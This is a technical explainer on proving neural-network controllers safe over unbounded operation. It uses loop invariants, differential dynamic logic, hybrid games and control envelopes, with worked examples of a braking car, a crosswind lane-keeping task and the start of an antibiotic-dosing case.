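# Proving a learned controller safe over unbounded operation with loop invariants

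## Controllers, physical systems and loops of unknown length

A loop invariant is a condition that holds when a program enters a loop and still holds after every pass through it. Computer scientists have used loop invariants since the 1960s to prove programs correct without running them. The technique also works for computer-controlled cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices, because their software runs in a loop in which it reads the sensors, picks an action, lets the machine move for a moment and starts again. If an engineer finds an invariant of this loop that rules out collisions, and the engineer's model of the machine is accurate, then the machine will not collide, however long it runs. But engineers increasingly train the part of the software that picks the action instead of writing it by hand, and training does not produce an invariant.

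### One control cycle

A car drives along a straight road toward a fixed obstacle. Its controller works in repeated *control cycles*. At the start of each cycle, the controller reads the position and speed and sets an acceleration, anywhere from full braking to full throttle, and the car moves with that acceleration until the next cycle begins. Engineers call the physical part, here the car on its road, the *plant*, and model it with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. The *state* is the list of current values of position, speed and acceleration. An *action* is whatever the controller sets, and a *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from a state.

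*Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) uses a nearly identical car. It has a maximum acceleration A, a maximum braking rate B and a maximum time T between control decisions, and it must not overshoot a goal. If an obstacle at position m replaces the goal, the *safety property* is x ≤ m, meaning that the car's position x is never beyond the obstacle. A safety property only rules out states. A car that stays parked short of the obstacle satisfies this one, so proving safety does not prove that the car gets anywhere.

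### The loop as a program with physics in it

The controller acts in jumps, while the car moves smoothly. A system that mixes the two is a *hybrid system*, and a proof about one is easier if both halves are in the same language. *Hybrid programs* are such a language, and *differential dynamic logic* is a logic for proving things about them. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds every hybrid program from six constructs:

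| Construct | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `a := −B` | The variable jumps to a new value (here: full braking) |
| Test | `?Q` | If Q is true, the run continues unchanged; if not, the run no longer counts |
| Differential equation | `x′ = v & Q` | The state evolves for any length of time, including zero, as long as Q stays true |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | Either α or β runs |
| Sequence | `α; β` | First α runs, then β |
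| Repetition | `α*` | α runs any number of times, including zero |

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) also use `a := ∗`, which lets the variable `a` take any value.

The car's model deliberately leaves open which branch runs, how long the car rolls and how many times the loop repeats. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Choice & Control*, explains the benefit with the example of a robot near an obstacle. The robot's real controller may check a complicated extra condition before accelerating, to save the battery or smooth the ride. The robot's model omits that condition and allows acceleration whenever the obstacle is more than 5 units away, and braking at any time. Every run of the real controller is then also a run of the model, so a safety proof for the model covers the real controller and any other controller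 whose runs the model allows.

The model discards any run that fails a test and does not count it as a safety violation. If a modeller writes tests that no action can pass, the system therefore counts as "safe" only because no run continues past its first decision.

With these pieces the braking car becomes:

`start → [(a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0})*] x ≤ m`

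The first three steps inside the loop are the controller. It picks any acceleration, the test removes the ones the car cannot produce, and a clock t goes back to zero. The curly braces hold the plant: position changes at rate v, speed at rate a, and the motion must stop before the clock passes T or the speed falls below zero, since braking does not make a car reverse. Stripped of detail, the formula has the shape that nearly all safety claims in this logic share:

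`start condition → [(controller; plant)*] safe`

Read aloud: if the start condition holds now, then after every run of the loop, however many passes it makes and however long each pass lasts, the state is safe. The square brackets stand for "after every run". (Angle brackets would stand for "after some run", which is how the logic expresses that a system can reach a goal.)

A formula about safety "after" a run usually also covers the states in the middle of a pass, including any where the system is unsafe before becoming safe again at the end. Platzer (2024) explains in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* that the motion may stop at any moment and the loop may end after any pass, so each state along the way is also the final state of some run.

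For the car as written, the formula is false under any sensible start condition, because in one of the runs the controller picks full throttle every time. To make it true, someone has to restrict the controller's choices and show that the restriction is enough. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for the logic, checks such arguments. Engineers and logicians have used it on train control, ground robots and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to Platzer, the ACAS X verification found 15 billion counterexamples.

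### An opponent who decides when to stop

The whole difficulty of unbounded operation comes from the star in the formula. One copy of "controller; plant" lets the controller make one decision, and two copies in a row let it make two. Platzer uses the example of a drive from the East Coast to the West Coast to show that no fixed number of copies is enough, so the star stands for every number of copies at once.

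The loop can be thought of as a game in which an opponent looks at the state after each pass and decides whether the loop runs again. Bohrer and Platzer (2021), in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such a loop *Demonic*. The opponent wins by stopping the loop in an unsafe state. A safety proof for the first thousand passes is not enough, because the opponent can choose to run one more, so the proof must cover every number of passes. The opponent also gives no notice before stopping, so the designer can never let the controller end a pass at high speed just short of the obstacle on the assumption that the trip is nearly over.

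In the car example the opponent also sets the length of each pass, anywhere from zero up to T. It can therefore make the passes ever shorter, so that time almost stops. Bohrer and Platzer allowed this in their safety proof, because a car that hardly moves does not crash, but they had to forbid it to prove that the car arrives.

Papers in this literature assign the players' names differently. The 2021 paper introduces Kaisar, a proof language for hybrid games, which are hybrid systems in which two players divide the choices. In Kaisar, the prover plays Angel and the adversary is Demon. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses the names the same way. In *CESAR* (2023), Demon stands in for the controller and decides whether a train accelerates or brakes. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) also makes Demon the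 controller, with Angel causing the disturbances. In *Constructive Hybrid Games*, Angel is whichever player is currently choosing.

The reversal comes from the game reading of the logic, where square brackets mean that Demon has a winning strategy. In an ordinary hybrid program, all the open choices belong to Angel, so Demon is the player who wants the system to be safe. The mathematics doesn't depend on the names. Here, "opponent" means the player who tries to make the system unsafe, whatever a given paper calls that player. A Demonic loop is a loop whose length the opponent controls.

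### Why five safe seconds are not enough

Much work on neural controllers proves safety only for a bounded time. Bounded-time tools compute every state a system can reach within a fixed period and check that none of them is unsafe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition among such tools. In one benchmark, a neural network operates a car's cruise control. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tools must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so the guarantee spans fifty control cycles.

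That is a real result, but it covers only one manoeuvre. Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Whoever certifies the car cannot know whether its owner will drive for five minutes or nine hours.

A check over a fixed period can pass an unsafe policy. In an invented example, the car starts 1,000 metres from the obstacle at 30 metres per second, and its policy always accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After 5 seconds the car has travelled 175 metres without a collision, but at 20 seconds it hits the obstacle. A 20-second check would catch the collision from this starting point but would miss it if the car started farther away.

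Extending the check one pass at a time does not solve the problem. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Control Loops & Invariants*, shows that unrolling the loop splits the claim into "safe at the start", "safe after one pass", "safe after two passes" and so on, plus a remainder that still contains the whole loop. If any of the finite pieces fails, the original claim is false, so unrolling is a good way to find bugs. If they all succeed, the remainder is still unproved, unless every state at the end of the checked period lies back inside the set of states from which the check began. In that case, the same argument applies to every later period, and the starting set serves as an invariant.

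### A policy made of numbers

A *learned policy* is a rule, produced by training, that maps states to actions. The cruise-control network in the competition is a small example. It takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration. It has five layers of 20 neurons each between its inputs and output. A layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds an offset to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs score well. Teuber and colleagues find networks attractive because a network can be trained for goals that are hard to write as rules, such as passenger comfort or energy efficiency.

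One rule in Platzer's lecture notes is to speed up if the obstacle is more than 5 units away and the speed is below 4, and to brake otherwise. It is easy to see that the rule is meant to keep enough room to stop. Nobody could tell that from reading the network's well over a thousand numbers, since no single weight represents it.

The hand-written rule, like the network, does not state its invariant, because the same text can be safe or unsafe depending on how often the controller makes a decision. If the units are metres and metres per second, 5 metres is ample for a robot with strong brakes and a decision every tenth of a second. With a decision only every two seconds, a robot moving at almost 4 metres per second can travel nearly 8 metres before its next chance to brake, and it hits the obstacle.

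Platzer requires that one pass of the entire loop body, including both the controller and the physics, preserve the invariant. If a car's brakes wear down, a condition that every pass used to preserve may therefore stop being an invariant, even though the weights in the car's network haven't changed.

A neural network makes an invariant harder to find. The designer of a hand-written controller usually had some reason for thinking it safe, which serves as a first draft of an invariant, but a trained controller may come with no such reason. The proof itself is also harder. Differential dynamic logic works by manipulating symbols, and Teuber and colleagues consider the numerical reasoning that networks of the usual size require far beyond what its proof rules are for.

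### Who finds the invariant?

The central question is how to find an invariant, a condition that a trained policy and its plant preserve together, and how to prove that they preserve it. The rule that turns an invariant into a safety proof is short, and the hard part is finding one. Bohrer and Platzer (2021) called finding the invariant "a key proof step where human insight is required" because hybrid systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly settle every question about their safety. In their account, undecidability forces a tradeoff on every method. Expressive logics need human insight if proofs are to scale, while more automatic tools restrict the systems and properties they accept, or approximate the physics.

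Undecidability is too weak a reason for this claim. Better software will not change the undecidability result, but the result rules out only a procedure that succeeds on every hybrid system. A program could still succeed on most of the cars and aircraft that people build, and human experts have no method that always works either. "Required" is better read as describing the tools of 2021. Even then it needed some qualification, since Bohrer and Platzer themselves mention that KeYmaera X's existing proof language had access to advanced methods of invariant search.

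Language models have since been used to search for invariants too. The prompts in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* give a model the full loop and the condition to maintain, ask for a simple strategy that keeps the system safe, and tell it to account carefully for infinite iterations if Demon controls the loop. Experiments can now test whether finding an invariant still requires human insight. A candidate invariant needs the same three proofs whether a person or a program proposed it.

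## The three proof obligations of a loop invariant

To show that the loop `(controller; plant)*` is safe, an engineer proposes an invariant J and proves three statements about it, the *proof obligations*:

1. The start condition implies J.
2. If J holds, then J holds again after every run of a single pass: `J → [controller; plant] J`.
3. J implies the safety property.

The invariant rule then yields `start → [(controller; plant)*] safe`. The star appears only in this conclusion. Obligations 1 and 3 concern single states, and obligation 2 concerns a single pass through the loop, so nobody has to reason about a whole trip. A condition that meets obligation 2 is *inductive*. *Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) states the rule with obligation 2 as its only premise, since the other two only connect J to the start and to the safety property.

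### Why one pass is enough

Any run of the loop makes a finite number of passes, say n. By obligation 1, J holds before the first pass. By obligation 2, if J holds before a pass, it also holds afterward. J therefore holds after all n passes, and by obligation 3 the resulting state is safe. This argument works for any n, so safety holds even if an opponent chooses n.

Obligation 2 covers every state in which J is true, whether or not the system ever reaches it. The engineer therefore doesn't have to work out which states the system can reach, but a sensible J can fail because of a state that never occurs.

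J must be neither too weak nor too strong. The condition "true" holds at the start and after every pass, but it does not rule out a collision. No state satisfies the condition "false", so it implies safety and no pass can break it, but it also cannot hold at the start.

J must also include any information that later passes need. A car that starts at 10 metres per second will soon change speed, so the proof of obligation 2 cannot rely on the starting speed. It can rely on the strength of the brakes, which is constant in the model. The checker for Kaisar, Bohrer and Platzer's proof language, keeps a fact about a variable's starting value available inside the loop, but only as a fact about the old value.

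### True but not inductive

Let d be the gap between the car and the obstacle, so safety means d ≥ 0. The gap shrinks at the car's speed, v. Suppose the car can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or brake at B = 5 m/s², and makes a new decision at least once every T = 1 second.

The safety property itself, d ≥ 0, is the obvious first candidate for J, but it fails obligation 2. At d = 5 and v = 10, the property holds, but even under full braking the car covers 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 metres in the next second and ends up 2.5 metres past the obstacle. The property meets obligation 3 trivially, and it meets obligation 1 if the car starts short of the obstacle.

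Still, d ≥ 0 may hold on every trip the car makes, for example if the controller never lets the car get within 5 metres of an obstacle at 10 metres per second. But the condition d ≥ 0 doesn't exclude that state, so the proof has to cover it too. A failure of obligation 2 therefore doesn't by itself show that the car is unsafe. The controller has a bug if the car can reach the state where the obligation fails. Otherwise the candidate is too weak, and the engineer has to add the condition that keeps the car out of that state.

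Here the missing ingredient is speed. Platzer finds the right condition by working out when a braking car stays short of a stoplight. After t seconds of braking, the car has covered vt − Bt²/2. This distance is greatest at t = v/B, when the car stops, and its value there is v²/(2B). The car is safe under braking if the gap is at least that large, which gives the stronger candidate:

`J:  v ≥ 0  and  v² ≤ 2Bd`

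J means that the car has enough room left to stop. It implies d ≥ 0, because v² is never negative. It also excludes the troublesome state, where v² = 100 is more than 2Bd = 2 · 5 · 5 = 50. No weaker condition works for this car, because if v² exceeds 2Bd, the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes all the way.

### When the car may accelerate

Accelerating costs room in two ways. The car gets closer to the obstacle, and it will need a longer distance to stop. After a full cycle of acceleration the speed is v + AT and the gap is d − vT − AT²/2. For J to hold at that point, the controller needs

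`(v + AT)² ≤ 2B(d − vT − AT²/2)`

which, solved for d, becomes

`d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)`

The first term is the stopping distance at the current speed. The last bracket is the distance the car covers during the cycle. It counts once because the car travels that distance, and another A/B times because the car needs that much extra room to brake away the speed it gained. At 10 metres per second the formula gives 10 + 1.4 · 11 = 25.4 metres, although the car could stop in 10 if it braked immediately. Any controller, hand-written or learned, preserves J if it accelerates only when this inequality holds and brakes otherwise.

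The following trace uses the most aggressive controller of this kind, which accelerates whenever it is allowed to. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

| Time (s) | Gap d | Speed v | J: v² ≤ 10d | Gap needed to accelerate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 ≤ 300 | 25.4 | accelerate |
| 1 | 19 | 12 | 144 ≤ 190 | 32.6 | brake |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7 | 49 ≤ 95 | 16.1 | brake |
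| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 ≤ 50 | 4.6 | accelerate |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 ≤ 20 | 8.6 | brake |
| 4.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 ≤ 4 | 1.4 | stay put |

At 3 seconds the car speeds up again with only 5 metres to go. This seems unsafe, but J still holds a second later, and the car stops 40 centimetres short of the obstacle. The trace is only an illustration, and obligation 2 covers all the other gaps and speeds too.

Bohrer and Platzer obtain the same inequality in Kaisar, which solves the equations of motion up to time T and substitutes the result into the formula for a safe gap. They generalise it by letting the controller choose any acceleration between −B and A and replacing A with the chosen value. The first version of the condition they print can approve an unsafe choice. Suppose the car is 0.45 metres from the obstacle, moving at 2 metres per second, and the controller brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared.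 The car needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle in less than half a second. But the solved equations describe a car that stops and then rolls backwards. At T = 1 they put it back at its starting position with a speed of −2 metres per second, and the inequality then requires only 0.4 metres of room, so the check passes. Bohrer and Platzer's fuller version prevents this by also requiring the predicted speed to be non-negative.

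### Handling the physics without solving it

The calculation above relied on a formula for the car's position at every moment. Such a formula is easy to find when acceleration is constant, but Platzer points out that most differential equations have no closed-form solution. When one exists, it often leads to arithmetic that no algorithm can decide. A proof of obligation 2 can often use only the rates of change instead of the solution.

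Take the braking car again. The second half of J is the claim that v² − 2Bd is at most zero. By the ordinary rules of calculus, this quantity changes at the rate 2v · v′ − 2B · d′. Under full braking v′ = −B and d′ = −v, so the rate is

`2v · (−B) − 2B · (−v) = 0`

The quantity v² − 10d stays constant while the car brakes, so if it is at most zero when braking starts, it stays at most zero until braking ends. In the trace, it is −46 at 1, 2 and 3 seconds (144 − 190, 49 − 95 and 4 − 50).

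Platzer's general rule for proving that a condition F stays true throughout the motion is to differentiate both sides of F, replace each derivative with the right-hand side of its differential equation, and check that the resulting formula holds everywhere the motion is allowed to go. A condition that one can prove this way is a *differential invariant*. For an equation e = 0, it is enough that the rate of change of e is zero, and for e ≤ 0, that the rate is never positive. This is induction again, with an instant of motion in place of a pass through the loop. The system starts inside the region that F describes, and the motion never leads out of it.

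The method also works when solutions are awkward to work with. In an example from Bohrer and Platzer, a point moves in a circle according to x′ = y and y′ = −x. The solution consists of sines and cosines, but proving that the point stays on the circle x² + y² = 1 takes one line, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0.

Acceleration needs a little more. Under acceleration A, the quantity v² − 2Bd grows at the rate 2v(A + B), so J on its own is not a differential invariant. It could not be one, since a car that accelerates for ever hits the obstacle. The proof has to use the clock t, which guarantees that the controller gets another turn by time T. A condition that does this is

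`2Bd − v² ≥ 2(A + B)(v(T − t) + A(T − t)²/2)`

The last bracket is the distance the car will cover in the rest of the cycle. At t = 0 the condition is the earlier acceleration inequality multiplied by 2B. Both sides fall at the same rate, 2(A + B)v, so the condition stays true. As long as t ≤ T and v ≥ 0, the right side cannot be negative, so J holds throughout the cycle. Bohrer and Platzer use a simpler invariant of this kind for a car whose controller sets the speed directly. Their invariant requires the gap to be at least v(ε − t), where ε is the length of the cycle, and both sides fall at rate v.

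The problem with d ≥ 0 also arises for differential invariants. If x starts positive and decays according to x′ = −x, it approaches zero but never reaches it. So x > 0 always holds, but the rate check fails because x is always decreasing. Bohrer and Platzer solve this with a *ghost*, an extra variable that exists only in the proof. They let y grow according to y′ = y/2 and choose its starting value so that xy² = 1. The rate of change of xy² is −xy² + xy² = 0, so xy² stays equal to 1, which requires x > 0. Platzer reports that some true properties cannot be proved without such extra variables.

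According to Platzer, with these additions differential dynamic logic can prove or disprove any proposed invariant that is expressible in real arithmetic, provided the plant's equations are polynomial. Checking an invariant against such a plant is therefore mechanical in principle.

### Does every safe system have an invariant?

Every safe system has an invariant that the rule can use to prove it safe. Platzer (2014) shows this in *Differential Game Logic*, as part of a completeness proof. The invariant is the condition "from here on, the loop stays safe however often it repeats". If the system is safe, the start condition implies this invariant. If the invariant is true now, it is still true after one more pass, so it is inductive. It also implies that the current state is safe.

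This invariant is useless in practice, because proving that it meets obligation 1 amounts to solving the original problem. The engineer needs a condition with the same effect that does not mention the loop. For the braking car, that condition is v² ≤ 2Bd. It holds in exactly the states from which the car can still avoid the obstacle, and checking it takes only simple arithmetic.

### Safe because nothing happens

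A controller that brakes on every cycle never gets the car far, but it meets the three obligations with the same J as the aggressive controller in the trace. Platzer compares the safety formula to classical partial correctness, which requires a program to give the right answer if it finishes but doesn't require it to finish.

A more dangerous case comes from tests that fail. Suppose the modeller forgets the brakes and gives the controller only one option:

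`?(d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)); a := A`

All three obligations still hold. From d = 30 and v = 10, the car accelerates for a second and reaches d = 19 and v = 12. The test then fails because the car would need 32.6 metres to accelerate again, and the model discards every attempt to continue. A real car would still be travelling at 12 metres per second toward an obstacle 19 metres away, and its controller would have no permitted action. Logicians call such a result *vacuous*. The proof is correct, but it covers the car only until the controller runs out of permitted actions.

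The usual remedy is a fallback that is always available. In the Kaisar version by Bohrer and Platzer, the controller accepts a proposed acceleration if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The braking case has the guard "true", and the proof checker requires the cases together to cover every possible state. An engineer can also prove separately that the loop body has at least one run from every state that satisfies J. This guarantee is weak because the run may have zero duration. Once the car in the trace has stopped, further braking would make its speed negative, which the model forbids. Braking then allows only runs of zero duration, so the model needs another option, a := 0, to let the car stand still while time passes.

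In a hybrid game, by contrast, a player who fails a test loses immediately, both in *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) and in the two-player logic it builds on. If the modeller makes the controller responsible for its own test, the car without brakes loses at d = 19 and cannot be proved safe. Platzer notes that a player may be unable to guarantee even that x² ≥ 0 at the end, because the other player can force them into a position with no legal move. A proof can still be vacuous if the modeller's assumptions about the environment contradict each other, because the opponent then has no legal move and the controller wins without doing anything.

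### What changes in a game

In the game reading, `[α] P` means that the prover, the player who wants to keep the system safe, has a winning strategy. Obligation 2 then means that from every state satisfying J, the prover has a strategy for ending one pass of the loop in J.

The invariant rule remains sound because the prover can reuse the one-pass strategy on each pass. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) builds the strategy for the whole loop this way. The prover derives the goal from the invariant if the opponent stops the loop, and otherwise shows that the next pass preserves the invariant.

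A close relative of the rule does not survive. For ordinary hybrid systems, logicians also use an *induction axiom*:

`[α*](P → [α] P) → (P → [α*] P)`

The axiom resembles the rule but assumes less. The rule requires P → [α] P to hold in every state, while the axiom requires it only after any number of passes of the loop. This doesn't affect soundness in a system without players, because "after any number of passes" covers every state that the loop can visit. In a game, it covers only the states that the prover's chosen strategy leads to, and the prover can choose a strategy that avoids states where the implication fails.

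*Differential Game Logic* illustrates the failure with soccer robots that must not run out of battery. In a smaller, invented example, a robot starts with two units of charge. On each pass, it either uses one unit or shuts down and loses all its charge. P means that some charge is left. The robot cannot keep P true forever, since the battery is empty after at most two passes. But it can make the axiom's assumption true by shutting down at once. With two units, P → [α] P holds because the robot could have used one unit and kept the other. With none, it holds trivially because P is false. It fails with one unit, but the robot never visits that state. The axiom would therefore wrongly imply that the robot can keep P true forever. The rule does not, because it also requires the implication to hold with one unit.

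Anyone who extends a prover from systems to games therefore has to check each of its axioms. Platzer's lecture slides, *Game Proofs & Separations*, list the axioms that fail for games alongside rules that still work.

### When the prover decides how long the loop runs

So far the opponent has decided when the loop stops. If the prover decides instead, the prover must reach a goal and stop there. Butte marks the difference by writing the controlling player's number next to each star. An invariant is not enough for a loop under the prover's control, because the parked car preserves J on every pass while never reaching the goal.

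Proving that a loop can reach a goal requires a measure of progress, a quantity that counts down to the goal. Platzer demonstrates this on a loop that subtracts 1 from x on each pass, proving that from any x ≥ 0 the prover can reach a state where x < 1. The measure is a number n with x < n + 1. The proof again has three parts. First, some such n exists at the start. Second, as long as n is positive, the prover can play a pass after which the condition holds for n − 1. Third, once n is zero or less, the condition implies x < 1. Unlike the invariant rule, which only requires each pass to preserve J, this rule requires each pass to bring the prover closer to the goal.

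Bohrer and Platzer prove safety and progress together for a vehicle that should stop as near as possible to a goal without passing it. On each pass, the controller sets the speed to the remaining gap divided by T, and the opponent chooses how long the pass lasts, from T/2 to T. The vehicle therefore covers at least half the remaining gap and at most all of it, so it never overshoots. While the gap is larger than a tolerance ε, each pass gains at least ε/2, and the proof uses this gain to measure progress. They prove that the vehicle ends within 2ε of the goal. For a goal 100 metres away and a tolerance of 1 metre, this measure gives a bound of about 200 passes. Seven are enough, because the gap at least halves each time, but the looser bound still suffices to prove that the vehicle arrives.

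Some winnable games cannot be proved winnable with a measure that counts down from a fixed number. In an example from *Differential Game Logic*, the prover wants to bring x into the range 0 ≤ x < 1. On each pass, the prover may either subtract 1 from x, or add 1 and then let the opponent increase x by any amount. If x starts at −0.5, the prover has to add 1, and the opponent can then make x arbitrarily large. The prover still wins by repeatedly subtracting 1, but no number of passes fixed in advance is sure to be enough, because the opponent has not yet chosen how much to increase x. Countdown proofs need such a number at the start, so they cannot handle this game. The win can still be proved in the logic by reasoning directly about the set of states from which the prover can win.

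## From a proved control rule to a neural network

The proof for the braking car covers any controller that accelerates only when the inequality leaves enough room and brakes otherwise. If the controller is a neural network, the only remaining step is to prove that it follows this rule in every state where J holds.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write this move as two statements. N is the network, and ψ is a condition on the function that turns the controller's inputs into its output:

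`ψ(N)`

`for all f:  ψ(f) → the system with controller f is safe`

Together, the statement about all f and the statement ψ(N) imply that the system with N is safe for any number of control cycles. The first contains the loop, the physics and the opponent. The network appears only in ψ(N), which contains no loop or physics.

The split suits the available tools. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that no one had verified a network of more than a few hundred neurons entirely inside an interactive theorem prover (a program that checks proofs as a person develops them). Specialised network verifiers handle up to millions of neurons, but they only check how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the car does next.

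ψ must be strict enough to guarantee safety but loose enough for a useful network to satisfy. If ψ is "always brake fully", the system is easy to prove safe, but no useful network satisfies ψ. If ψ is "never accelerate at more than 2 m/s²", almost any network can satisfy it, but the car can still crash.

### From an envelope to a condition on one action

Teuber and colleagues obtain ψ from a safety proof that already exists. They call their method VerSAILLE, for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes". It starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that allows certain actions in each state without choosing among them. For the braking car, one envelope is

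`a := −B  ∪  (a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ v + aT ≥ 0 ∧ (v + aT)² ≤ 2B(d − vT − aT²/2)))`

The car may always brake fully. It may also use any other acceleration within its limits, provided that after a full cycle its speed is not negative and J still holds. Checking the end of the cycle is enough because v² − 2Bd never decreases during the cycle.

An engineer then proves in KeYmaera X that the loop is safe with this envelope as its controller and J as its invariant. Teuber and colleagues' main example is a cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. Its envelope allows the cruise control to brake fully, keep the relative speed constant, or choose another acceleration that passes a test. The invariant is nearly the same as J: p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², where p is the gap to the car in front and v is the relative speed.

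The envelope is a program, and a network verifier needs a formula. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for monitoring controllers in operation, derives the formula from the program. The result is the *controller condition* C, which is true only if the envelope allows the chosen action in the current state. For the braking car:

`C:  a = −B  or  (−B ≤ a ≤ A  and  v + aT ≥ 0  and  (v + aT)² ≤ 2B(d − vT − aT²/2))`

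In this simple case, the choice in the envelope becomes an "or", and the test stays the same. The full formula also requires the controller to leave d and v unchanged, since it can set only the acceleration. C contains no programs or quantifiers, so anyone with the current values can evaluate it by arithmetic.

ModelPlex comes with a guarantee about C:

`C → ⟨envelope⟩ (a has the chosen value)`

Whenever C is true for an action, some run of the envelope picks exactly that action. C may also reject an action that the envelope allows, which reduces flexibility but not safety.

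### A program that mirrors the network

The goal is a theorem about the loop with the network in it, and differential dynamic logic can only express theorems about hybrid programs. Teuber and colleagues therefore describe the network by a hybrid program, which they call its *nondeterministic mirror*:

`a⁺ := ∗; ?(a⁺ is the network's output for d and v); a := a⁺`

The program picks an arbitrary number, discards the run unless the network's output equals that number, and then sets the acceleration to that number. This test is one long arithmetic formula. For example, a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero contributes the clause "either the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is zero". Teuber and colleagues prove that such a formula exists for feed-forward networks with any of the usual activation functions, including smooth ones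 such as the sigmoid.

A test in the controller can make a safety proof vacuous if no run passes it. Here one choice of a⁺ always passes, because the network has an output for every input. The mirror gives the theorem an exact meaning, and nobody has to work with the long formula in KeYmaera X.

### The query "J and not C"

A network verifier then tries to satisfy the query `J and not C` by searching for a state in which J holds and the network's output violates C.

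In the state d = 19 and v = 12 from the earlier trace, again with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1, J holds because 144 ≤ 190. If the network outputs −3, the car's speed after one second is 9 and the gap is 8.5, so C is true, because 81 ≤ 85. If the network outputs −2, the speed is 10 and the gap is 8, so C is false, because 100 > 80. The car would then need 10 metres to stop and have only 8. Any output from −5 to about −2.83 makes C true in this state. The verifier has to determine whether the network's output makes C true in every state where J holds, and there are infinitely many such states.

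Outside J, the network may output anything, because the proof for the envelope does not cover those states.

If the verifier finds no solution to the query, the theorem by Teuber and colleagues gives

`start → [(mirror; plant)*] safe`

The proof is by induction over the passes of the loop. J holds at the start. If J holds before a pass, the network's output satisfies C, because the query has no solution. The envelope could therefore have picked the same action, so the pass is also a pass of the envelope's loop, and the KeYmaera X proof guarantees that J holds again at the end. The network's loop *refines* the envelope's loop, meaning that every run of the network's loop is also a run of the envelope's. Obligations 1 and 3 need no new proof, since neither involves the controller. If the engineer retrains the network, they only have to run the query again.

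Networks are reliable at best on the range of inputs they were trained on, so Teuber and colleagues let the engineer limit the query to such a range. For the cruise control, they use gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. To keep the theorem true, they add a test at the end of each pass that discards any run that has left the range. The guarantee then holds for any number of cycles, but only while the car stays within the range. A car that falls more than 100 units behind the one in front is in no danger, but the theorem no longer covers it. The theorem applies again only if the car returns to the range in a state that satisfies J.

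### A car in a crosswind

An engineer can also find ψ without an envelope by attempting the system proof with an unknown controller and noting what the proof must assume about it. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem published in 1990 by Boyer, Green and Moore, who used a conventional controller.

A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. Its distance y from the centre line must stay between −3 and 3. The wind speed w changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures y with an error of at most 0.25. The controller N receives the new reading and the previous one, s, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity u. One pass of the loop is:

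```
new w = w + shift
new y = y + u + new w
new s = new y + error
new u = u + N(new s, s)
```

The proof by induction needs a single fact about N. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

`|N(new s, s) + 2·(new s) − s| < 1.25`

The expression 2·(new s) − s gives the car's position after the next step if it keeps drifting as it did in the last one. The network has to correct this drift so that the predicted position is within 1.25 metres of the centre line. For example, if the readings are 0.5 and then 1, the extrapolated position is 1.5, and the network must change the velocity by an amount between −2.75 and −0.25.

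Subtracting the worst-case errors from the 3 metres leaves 1.25. The new reading counts twice in the extrapolation, so its error contributes up to 0.5. The previous reading's error contributes up to 0.25, and the wind can shift by 1 before the car arrives. These add up to 1.75, and 3 − 1.75 = 1.25.

An invariant that makes the induction work is

`|y| ≤ 3  and  |s − y| ≤ 0.25  and  |y + u + w| < 2`

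The sum y + u + w is the car's next position if the wind stays the same. If this sum is within 2 metres of the centre line, a wind shift of at most 1 cannot push the car off the road, and the condition on N ensures that the next sum is within 2 metres too. The invariant does not limit the wind speed or the velocity, which can both grow for ever as long as they nearly cancel.

The theorem holds for every sequence of permitted wind shifts and sensor errors, not just on average. However, the model moves in discrete steps, and a more realistic one would use differential equations. The task is also easy, since a controller that returns s − 2·(new s) satisfies the condition perfectly without any training. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) first verified a network for this car in *Vehicle*. Their network had more than 20,000 nodes, a size they call "complete overkill". They chose it to show that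 the system proof does not get harder as the network grows. Earlier proofs of this kind in the theorem prover Coq had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

### A dose of antibiotic

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a plant that changes continuously. Its controller doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and may fail to cure the infection if it is too low. At regular intervals, a network receives the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the next dose. The system is safe if the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

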